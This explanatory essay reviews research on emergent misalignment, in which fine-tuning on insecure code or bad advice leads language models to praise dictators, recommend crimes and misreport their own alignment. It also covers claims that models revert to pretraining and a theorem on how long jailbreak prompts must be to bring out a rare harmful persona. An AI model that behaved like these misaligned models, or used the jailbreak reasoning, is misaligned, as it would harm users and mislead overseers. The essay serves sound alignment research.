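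Some of the inconsistency looked like switching. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and question, the insecure GPT-4o gave answers at least four points apart. This happened twice in the control and never in the original. The researchers sampled replies with very little randomness, so two opposite answers must have been almost equally likely in these cases. A mixture of personas would produce such jumps, although they affected fewer than 4% of the combinations.

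A general loss of ability doesn't seem to be the cause. None of the four models became measurably worse on a broad test of knowledge, and the insecure GPT-4o got 300 out of 300 on a simple lookup task with the same answer format. The effects on GPT-4o also appeared on a personality questionnaire. Other harmful data had much smaller effects. Training two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice raised $S$ by only 4 to 16%, though Costa and Vicente also used a lower learning rate for those runs.

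They then looked inside Qwen3-235B. They gave each version 1,000 persona prompts, recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the personas vary along:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one direction. If the variance is spread evenly over four directions, the ratio is 4. If one direction has 70% of it and three others have 10% each, the ratio is about 1.9. In the model's final layer, the ratio fell 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than in the control. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the control was only half a percentage point.

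Moving every persona by the same amount in the same direction would leave this ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift towards darkness can't explain the drop. Uniform reweighting can't easily explain it either. If every prompt gave the same extra weight to one dark persona, and the activations blended accordingly, all the points would move the same fraction of the way towards a single point, which also leaves the ratio unchanged. Unequal reweighting could lower the ratio, for instance if the dark persona took over some roles more than others. But Costa and Vicente found that the original models scored low on care and fairness when they played toxic characters, while the insecure versions still scored high, so selecting one of those characters would not have produced the insecure versions' profile.

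Fine-tuning can therefore change the content of the other personas, which wouldn't happen under strict selection. The internal evidence is limited because it comes from one model with one training run per condition. The study also concerns fine-tuning of finished chat models, and ordinary post-training may affect the set of personas differently.

### Do models revert to their pretraining?

If the old personas or the old position survive, further training might bring them back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a built-in tendency to revert, which they call elasticity. Their argument relies on the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. They treat training as the joint compression of a huge pretraining dataset $D_1$, a much smaller alignment dataset $D_2$ and a still smaller set of new data $D_3$. They then ask how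 the compression of the first two gets worse as $D_3$ grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

A higher $\gamma_i$ means the model compresses dataset $i$ less well, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, new training damages the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force. The derivation assumes a particular data distribution. It also doesn't account for the order of training, although in practice the alignment data comes after the pretraining data.

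In one experiment, researchers saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots on the replies of earlier ones and vice versa. Training later snapshots on earlier replies produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on a general instruction dataset. However, the loss also depends on how predictable the replies are, so the result may only mean that the earlier snapshots wrote text that was easier to imitate.

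In another experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples in the first round had higher scores at first, but their scores fell faster in the second round and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and models with more pretraining.

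This crossover is surprising on both pictures. If each example moves the log-odds or the dial by a fixed amount, extra positive examples should never leave the model worse off. A pull towards the starting point that grows with distance would bring the two models closer together, but it wouldn't let one overtake the other. The extra positive training probably changed something else. It may have taught the model to distinguish good replies from bad ones more sharply, so each negative example then had more effect.

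Calling this a reversion is also questionable, because training on unsafe answers pushes a model towards unsafe answers whether or not its pretraining pulls it that way. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single training examples and reports that some trigger reversion more than others. A better test of elasticity would be to train the model on harmless data about an unrelated subject and see whether the old behaviour came back.

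### Changing the starting point

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such a test as part of a larger experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each and varied only what the training text contained about AI. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AIs faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These changes alter each persona's weight at the start of post-training on the mixture picture, and the model's starting position on the trait-space picture.

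The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. They tested the models on 2,671 scenarios, each with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training, told it is an AI assistant | After post-training, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
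|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that persisted through post-training. They also lowered the base model's rate from 40% to 6% on 1,503 other scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents.

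The documents about badly behaved AIs made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it was clearly better than the ordinary model. In the simplest version of either picture, identical training shifts every model by the same amount, in log-odds or along the dial, so the models should stay in the same order. But going by the first two columns, post-training lowered the log-odds of a misaligned choice by 0.15 in the ordinary model and by 1.0 in the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, and raised them by 0.3 in the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

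Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. On the mixture picture, the documents may have created a more distinct misaligned persona, so that each good example counted more heavily against it. On the trait-space picture, they may have given the model a clearer direction to move away from. Either account could explain the crossover that Ji and colleagues found. But timing seems to matter. When Tice and colleagues added the bad documents only near the end of base training, the base models chose the misaligned option at least 67% of the time. After post-training they still chose it about 47% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

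Their personality test results are slight evidence for a trait space. The documents about well-behaved AIs greatly reduced misaligned choices and lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but hardly changed the "big five" traits. If the documents had promoted a complete new persona, one might expect those traits to change too. A mixture of personas can still explain this if its good and bad AIs are equally outgoing and conscientious.

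To test for elasticity, the researchers fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs is the most informative case, because post-training had moved it the furthest and any reversion should have been obvious. This stability is evidence against a constant pull back to pretraining, at least in models of this size. Ji and colleagues may just have observed how quickly a model learns the opposite of what it was recently taught.

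However, a good starting point did not protect the models from harmful fine-tuning. Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining text consistently helped. The mixture picture easily explains this. The difference between a 45% and a 9% chance of misbehaving is 2.1 in log-odds, while a single reckless answer shifted the log-odds by 3.8 in the example of the two advisers, and these datasets contain thousands of answers. The continuous picture explains the result equally well, since enough training to change a trait would also cancel the benefit of a better starting point.

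## Why can a little fine-tuning change the whole character?

Tice and colleagues' models misbehaved on all kinds of questions after training on bad advice about a single subject. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

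How often this happens depends on the questions and the model. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the results were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The paper also reports a repeat of the experiment on 12 open models. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs.

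Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the flawed code stayed the same but the user asked for it for a security course. The misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intention matters more than the code. However, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, could not reproduce this difference in a smaller open model. Versions trained on the security-course data gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for versions trained on the original data.

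### What each picture expects

On the mixture picture, every flawed answer is evidence about who is writing. A malicious persona is more likely than a well-meaning one to slip a security flaw into somebody's program, so fine-tuning raises the malicious persona's weight, and its opinions about dictators come along with it. Marks and colleagues explain the effect this way. If the user has asked for flawed code, a well-meaning persona would supply it too, and the answer is no longer evidence of malice. (Inoculation prompting, a way of making harmful training data less damaging, relies on this.)

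In the trait-space picture, fine-tuning moves the model in whatever direction improves its predictions fastest. Becoming more malicious in general may take a smaller change to the weights than learning a special rule about code. If the user has asked for flawed code, the model doesn't need to become more malicious, because a helpful model would already comply.

Both pictures can therefore explain why the effect is broad, but they differ on which traits must change together. If a model mixes the Assistant with just one villain, the mix determines all its traits at once, so a model that becomes more harmful must also describe itself differently. In a trait space, the model could become much more harmful and still describe itself as before.

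### The toxic persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice can produce emergent misalignment, as insecure code does. The advice covered eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones.

The researchers then trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding bad answers made this model broadly misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. A score carries far less information than a full example of a villain's writing, so acting like a villain was probably already within the model's abilities and easy to bring out.

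The researchers looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's activations on pretraining text. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, activates in ordinary documents on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

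On its own, this looks like fine-tuning selected a villain from pretraining, but the other features complicate that explanation. Several of them represent sarcasm or satire and produce different misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it give more factually wrong answers, while steering with a sarcasm feature did. The fine-tuned models also differed from one another. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one feature.

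*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar variety in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with each of the three strongest features produced a different kind of answer to the same question. With one, the model demanded worship from the whole world; with another, it lectured about the proper roles of men and women; and with the third, it called for mass mobilisation. These features could be several misaligned personas, or they could be dimensions, in which case a model can become misaligned by moving along any of them.

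Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The early internal change could have been a small movement towards malice in a continuous trait space, or a small increase in the weight of a villain among several discrete personas.

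### A structure that exists before the harmful training

Wang and colleagues looked for features that had changed after fine-tuning. Nadaf instead extracted a structure from an open chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

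Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and, for each, kept the four directions that captured most of the difference. The activations have 5,120 dimensions, so two random sets of four directions would overlap by less than 0.1%, but the sets for different subjects overlapped by 51% on average. The model evidently represents a reckless speaker in much the same way whether the subject is sport or code. About 82% of the shared structure lay outside a comparable structure for writing style, so style alone doesn't explain the overlap.

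Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf also did the reverse, adding the structure at increasing strengths to the activations of the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

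A gradual rise like this is consistent with both a continuous trait and a discrete villain persona whose log-odds increase steadily. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that the broad effect is an accident of training, in which updates for the narrow task happen to disturb unrelated behaviour. Nadaf argues that the bad answers instead serve as evidence about their author, and that training revises a representation of that author the model already has.

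Removing the structure after fine-tuning worked much less well. Removing it from the finished model's activations while the model wrote its answers eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing it out of the weights, but none worked. After one of these edits, adding the structure back to the activations restored misalignment at the same dose as before, and about 97% of the structure had re-formed in the space Nadaf had cleared. All three edits used the same way of translating activations into weights, so a different method might work.

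The prevention result is hard to interpret because, with the structure removed, the model also didn't learn to give the bad advice. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf can't rule out that the procedure removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. The evidence also comes from one model, at one size and with one training method. Because this was already a chat model, the structure may come from post-training rather than pretraining.

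### Harmful models that call themselves good

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested the package prediction more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on six kinds of harmful data: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, extreme sports advice, bad legal advice, bad security advice and insecure code. They then measured how harmful each model was and how it described itself.

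Each model answered 350 questions on subjects such as discrimination and dangerous activities ten times each, and a judge scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. A model counted as harmful on a question if the worst of its ten replies scored above 3. By this measure, the financial, medical and sports models were harmful on 87 to 93% of questions, the legal model on 92%, the security model on 97% and the insecure-code model on 65%. Every model's rate was lower for a single reply, so none was consistently harmful.

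To test self-description, Weckauff and colleagues had each model read 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and choose the one it resembled more. The financial, medical and sports models nearly always chose the misaligned AI, while the legal, security and insecure-code models always chose the aligned one. The paper calls the first group "coherent" personas and the second "inverted" ones. The division was similar but less extreme when they repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B.

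| Training data | Qwen chooses the misaligned description | Llama chooses the misaligned description | Llama picks its own harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 14% | 41% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 25% |

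The last column comes from a test in which a model saw one of its own replies next to an invented one and chose the reply it was more likely to write. One of the two replies was always harmful and the other harmless. Qwen's financial model picked its own harmful replies 99% of the time, but did no better than chance when its own reply was harmless. The insecure-code version picked 97% of its harmless replies and only 14% of its harmful ones. These models seem to choose whichever reply suits the character they claim to be, rather than recognise their own writing.

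The split was less complete on other measures. When the models rated themselves on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted ones scored 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model, so harmful training had somewhat changed how they described themselves. When the models predicted how harmful a judge would find their answers, all six erred towards the middle of the scale, and the two groups didn't differ.

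After the harmful training, the researchers also trained the financial, medical and sports models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious. The models became less harmful and rated themselves as less misaligned. Examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harm by a similar amount, perhaps because both sets remind the model that it is an AI assistant. When the consciousness training came before the harmful training, the models rated themselves as more misaligned but were about as harmful as without it.

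These results count against a single villain that fine-tuning selects as a package. If there were only one, the security model and the financial model would have to describe themselves in similar ways, because they are about equally harmful. Instead, one always identifies with the aligned AI and the other almost never does. Weckauff and colleagues also found that the direction for harmful behaviour in the models' activations is nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment, which suggests two separate dials. (It also means that asking a model whether it is misaligned is an unreliable way to monitor it.)

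Someone who favours the mixture picture could reply that there are two villains, one who boasts about being bad and one who pretends to be good. With the Assistant, that makes three personas, which is enough for harmfulness and self-description to vary independently. The pretending villain is plausible, because someone who hides a security flaw in a customer's program would presumably also lie about their intentions.

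The origin of the data gives this reply some support. All three datasets that produced coherent personas come from Turner and colleagues, and the other three come from elsewhere. Vetter and colleagues, who also used the legal and security data, mention that its makers had filtered out overtly harmful answers. So the difference in results may come from how well hidden the harm is, rather than from the subject of the data. One could test this by training one model on bad medical advice from the filtered collection and another on the same advice rewritten to be blatant.

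The explanation based on a single villain persona could also hold if the villain's weight depended on the question. The villain might give the advice, while the Assistant answers questions about the model itself. But we would then need to explain why this happens after fine-tuning on legal advice and not after fine-tuning on financial advice. Adding a persona or a switching rule for each new result would make the mixture picture compatible with any result. The picture would be more convincing if the same few personas also accounted for behaviours that weren't used to define them.

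### How far the harm spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful examples tended to answer less maliciously the further a question was from those examples. If fine-tuning had simply turned a model into a villain, it should be malicious about everything. The researchers measured distance in the original model's activations, using 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That probably overstates how well distance predicts the maliciousness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer that gave the best result.

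Three of the four datasets consist of advice, and open-ended questions lie closer to them. Open-ended questions also leave more room for a malicious answer, which might explain the correlation between distance and harm. But for insecure code, the researchers found no relationship between distance and open-endedness, and harm still decreased with distance.

They then compared these models with ones they had only instructed to be evil. The instructed models were also malicious, but distance had no consistent effect, with correlations ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. A mixture of personas is consistent with this result if fine-tuning raises the villain's weight mainly in contexts that resemble the training data, but then fine-tuning hasn't selected one persona for the whole model.

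The direction of change also depends on the data. In the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, the direction that separates misaligned from aligned activations was similar whether the model was trained on medical advice or financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77). The direction after training on insecure code was unrelated to the medical one (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model increased them to 15.3%.

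This can be consistent with Nadaf's finding that code shares a structure with the other subjects, because Nadaf measured how a model represents a reckless speaker before harmful training, while Li and colleagues measured what the training changed. A model can have a general representation of recklessness that training on some harmful datasets uses more than training on others. When Li and colleagues converted datasets between advice and code without changing their content, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average, so the form of the examples matters as well as the character they imply.

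In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found another difference between emergent misalignment and role-play. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell true statements from false ones. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and tested it on false statements that the character would have believed. The probe's scale runs from 0, typical of false statements, to 1, typical of true ones. Fine-tuning the model to play a character raised these statements by only 0.05, so the model still represented them as false even though it said what the character would have said.

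Emergent misalignment had a larger effect. After harmful fine-tuning, false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible rose by 0.28. When the researchers presented a false claim as something the misaligned model had said and then challenged the claim, the model defended it 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the models that had learned to play historical characters.

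Harmful fine-tuning should leave the model's representation of truth unchanged if selecting a persona always works like casting an actor, but the mixture picture doesn't require selection to work that way. A villain could replace the Assistant and speak for itself, rather than being a role the Assistant plays, as Darwin would be. More intensive character training, in which the model learns from a written description of the character and then from its own reflections in that role, falls in between. It raised the statements by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. So how deeply a character takes hold seems to vary by degrees, which is easier to explain as movement or refinement than as pure selection.

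### Is the change sudden?

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reported a sharp transition during harmful fine-tuning. They froze the model's original weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights that could learn a single direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the model's misbehaviour showed the transition too. One might expect such a sudden change of direction if the model had found a new persona and switched to it.

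Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, using the risky answers first, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. The adapter changed direction abruptly around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In the later phases, the model's behaviour changed again without an abrupt turn. So an abrupt turn in the weights is not a reliable sign that the character has changed.

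The timing of misalignment may be more informative than its sharpness. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code at regular intervals during training. The insecure-code models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before any misalignment was measurable. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was still aligned at step 8 of 40, when it had learned nearly all of the task. Developers could therefore often avoid the problem by stopping training early.

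This order of events is hard to reconcile with a strict selection account. If the model learned to write insecure code by adopting a villain persona, the villainous behavior should appear when the insecure code does. It looks more as if the model first learned a narrow habit and its character changed afterward. But the model might have adopted the persona in coding conversations first and in others later, or an early change in character might have been too small to detect.

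Nadaf's measurements support the idea of an early, invisible change. Nadaf calculated how the first step of training would alter the probability of prepared good and bad answers to unrelated questions, rather than counting misaligned answers. Training on insecure code already favoured the bad answers, by about 7% more than training on the same code for a security course. The difference is small, and most of the shift happened with any training text, even harmless conversation.

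In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards a purely narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They looked for a model that had learned the harmful task equally well but remained better aligned in general, and found no strong example. This suggests the broad solution is hard to avoid once training has gone far enough. They also found that a model's activations on a question before the harmful training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, in line with Li and colleagues' result.

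### The way back

Realignment, the reversal of emergent misalignment by further training, can be fast. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, the rate fell to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

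If each example added a fixed amount to the log-odds, 120 good examples could not cancel 6,000 bad ones. But fine-tuning doesn't apply Bayes' rule to one example after another. It adjusts the model to make each training reply more probable, and the adjustment shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the replies. For a mixture of two personas, the push that a reply $y$ gives to the bad persona's log-odds $\ell$ is

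$$\frac{d \log p(y)}{d\ell} = r(y) - w$$

where $w$ is the bad persona's current weight and $r(y)$ is the weight that Bayes' rule would give it after seeing the reply. Take the two financial advisers again. When the reckless adviser has a weight of 10%, a reckless answer gives a push of 0.73. At a weight of 99%, another reckless answer gives a push of only 0.01, while a careful answer gives one of 0.30 in the opposite direction, about 30 times as strong. Thousands of bad examples can therefore leave a model in a state that a few good ones will undo.

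A dial behaves in a similar way, since training turns it little further once the model predicts the data well. Fast realignment is therefore compatible with both pictures. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, the model realigned on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one realigned on secure code. Its general character had recovered, but some of the narrow habit remained. Together with the late onset of misalignment, this suggests that the habit and the character are partly separate.

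Rao and colleagues at first saw even faster realignment. Their model recovered after just 40 safe answers and then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and risky advice could once more make the model misaligned.

Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment and its reversal are both fragile and depend on superficial properties of the data. Nadaf replies that the difference in length was in safe answers that Rao and colleagues had generated, not in the data of earlier studies, and that correcting it removed the apparent immunity rather than the misalignment. If Nadaf is right, Wang and colleagues' result stands, but researchers could still easily mistake an effect of formatting for a change of character.

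### Why villains in stories aren't enough

If training data works as evidence about a persona, text that displays a character should have more effect than text that merely contains mistakes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small open models in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They told a model to be evil, had it answer everyday questions about health, careers and cars, and compared training on those answers with training on incorrect advice. The evil answers made the models strongly misaligned but left their general knowledge intact, while the incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment and lowered their scores on a knowledge test.

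The researchers also trained models to be sycophantic or to invent facts confidently, and each trait carried over to subjects outside the training data. This result fits a continuous space in which traits can vary separately. A mixture of discrete personas could also produce it, since pretraining text contains many flatterers and liars as well as villains.

However, Vetter and colleagues found that training on text that displays a villain is not sufficient to cause emergent misalignment. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation. They turned these texts into replies to invented requests and trained three models on them. The models mostly became incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32%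 of the time.

The results were quite different when another model used the same documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers. Training on these synthetic examples produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with less than 10% incoherence. Synthetic examples based on random documents produced 4.0% in the same model, so the villainous content contributed to the misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues consider one possible explanation: fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and synthetic answers do this efficiently because they sound like an assistant. A story about a villain is only weak evidence that the Assistant is a villain. The trait-space picture needs a similar qualification, because training on text about malice evidently doesn't move the model's own position very far. The experiment can't show whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written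 style makes the difference. Training on answers that people wrote from the start as an assistant's replies would help to separate the two.

### Could persona selection have explained the opposite result?

In a reply to the persona selection post, one reader objected that persona selection could have explained the absence of emergent misalignment just as plausibly. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know any better, so if a model had learned to write insecure code and remained kind, one could have said that it had selected the persona of a mediocre programmer. The reader argued that predictions made in advance would therefore be worth much more than explanations of known results.

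One of the authors answered that the training data doesn't look like ordinary carelessness. In each example, the model fills in a few missing lines of a program, and those lines always contain a vulnerability, often for no apparent reason. The author estimated that about a sixth of the examples insert an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. The author said it would be implausible for such behaviour to be associated more with good intentions than with malice or sarcasm.

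The reader wasn't persuaded, because careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose one programmer in a thousand is malicious, and malicious programmers are ten times as likely to leave a certain flaw. Someone who leaves the flaw then has only about a 1% chance of being malicious. On this reasoning, a model that stayed harmless 99% of the time would have confirmed the theory. The author replied that the model should be compared with itself before fine-tuning. In this example, the chance of malice has risen tenfold from 0.1%, and emergently misaligned models do behave well most of the time.

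The author's reply is right about the direction of the change but doesn't address how large it should be. The number of examples matters because a careless programmer makes occasional mistakes, while someone who leaves a flaw in every one of 6,000 programs is probably doing it on purpose. If training were strict Bayesian selection, it should have settled almost completely on the saboteur. A misalignment rate of 6% would then mean either that the saboteur is usually pleasant about other things or that the selection was far from complete, and the persona selection model allows both.

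The author also pointed to an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use outdated bird names. The model began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States had 38 states. The reader admitted that this was harder to explain away, since few people today use such names. In response to the concern about hindsight, the author said that nobody had gone looking for evidence to fit a finished theory, because emergent misalignment had itself persuaded many observers, including the author, to take personas more seriously.

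A theory can be too flexible even if its supporters arrived at it in good faith. Weckauff and colleagues note that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent a persona will be after fine-tuning. A stronger test would be to predict from a new dataset, before any training, whether the resulting model will admit to being misaligned.

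## How does jailbreak risk differ between the two pictures?

In a jailbreak, the attacker has to change the model's behaviour through conversation alone, without the access to training that harmful fine-tuning requires. On the mixture picture, the attacker's text has to raise the weight of a harmful persona, while on the trait-space picture it has to move the model's character to a harmful position.

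### Why a rare persona can still be dangerous

Wolf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a harmful persona remains within an attacker's reach however small its weight is. Their theorem gives the ill-behaved component a weight $w$ greater than zero and scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). It relies on the two conditions mentioned earlier: the component's average score must stay below some negative ceiling after any prompt, and each new sentence it writes must add more than a fixed amount $\beta$ to its log-odds on average. For any margin $\varepsilon$, there is then a prompt of

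$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model's average score is less than $\varepsilon$ above that ceiling.

The prompt in the proof is sampled from the ill-behaved component. Each sentence adds at least $\beta$ to that component's log-odds on average, so a long enough prompt overcomes the component's low starting weight. From then on, the model behaves almost exactly as that component would.

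The number of sentences a jailbreak needs depends on the logarithm of the harmful persona's weight, so making the persona much rarer lengthens the attack only modestly. Suppose each sentence adds exactly 1 to the persona's log-odds. A persona with a weight of one in a million starts at −13.8 and needs about 14 sentences to reach the same weight as the rest of the model combined. A persona a million times rarer, with a weight of one in a trillion, needs about 28.

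Wolf and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem for common safeguards. If the developer puts an example of good behaviour before every conversation, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of that example. In a conversation, the model's own polite refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker must also outweigh them. If the developer generates 100 replies and shows the user the best one, the attacker needs only 4.6 more sentences in our example, because the number of replies also enters the formula as a logarithm.

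In an experiment with Llama 2 13B Chat and a badly behaved version of it, about three sentences were enough to bring out the bad behaviour. The model's default safety instructions delayed this by about one sentence.

They also compared the chat model with its base model. Each sentence of bad text carried about five times as much evidence in the chat model, so post-training may make a harmful persona rarer but also easier to recognise. The first effect raises the amount of bad text needed to bring out the persona, and the second lowers it. Suppose the persona has a weight of one in a hundred in the base model, where each sentence adds 0.2 to its log-odds. It then takes 23 sentences to reach even odds. If post-training lowers the weight to one in a million but each sentence adds 1, it takes only 14. Wolf and colleagues leave this possibility as a conjecture.

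The theorem's proof requires some part of the model to stay harmful from one reply to the next. The single-persona model has no such part, so a long prompt has nothing to bring out. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, and the theorem is sometimes taken to mean that an attacker can bring out any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists. An attacker can't ask the harmful component to write it, though Wolf and colleagues' experiment suggests that another badly behaved model can write it instead.

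### The same attack on a continuous trait

Now suppose that the model has no separate harmful persona. It has one harmfulness trait, and it infers from the conversation what value the trait should take. It starts with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The attacker's messages each point to a value of 10, but unreliably, with a noise variance of 9. By Bayes' rule, the model's estimate after $n$ messages is

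$$\hat{z}_n = \frac{10n}{n+9}$$

The 9 appears because nine messages carry as much information as the model's starting distribution. The estimate reaches 1 after one message, 5 after nine, and 9 only after 81.

Suppose a model complies with harmful requests when the trait is above 6. The table compares the continuous trait with the mixture, in which a harmful persona has a weight of one in a million. The last column gives the probability that the trait is above 6, given the messages so far.

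| Sentences or messages | Mixture: weight of the harmful persona | Trait space: estimated trait | Trait space: chance that the trait is above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 | almost 0% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 3.6 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2% | 5.3 | 14% |
| 14 | 55% | 6.1 | 56% |
| 18 | 98% | 6.7 | 88% |
| 27 | almost 100% | 7.5 | 99.9% |

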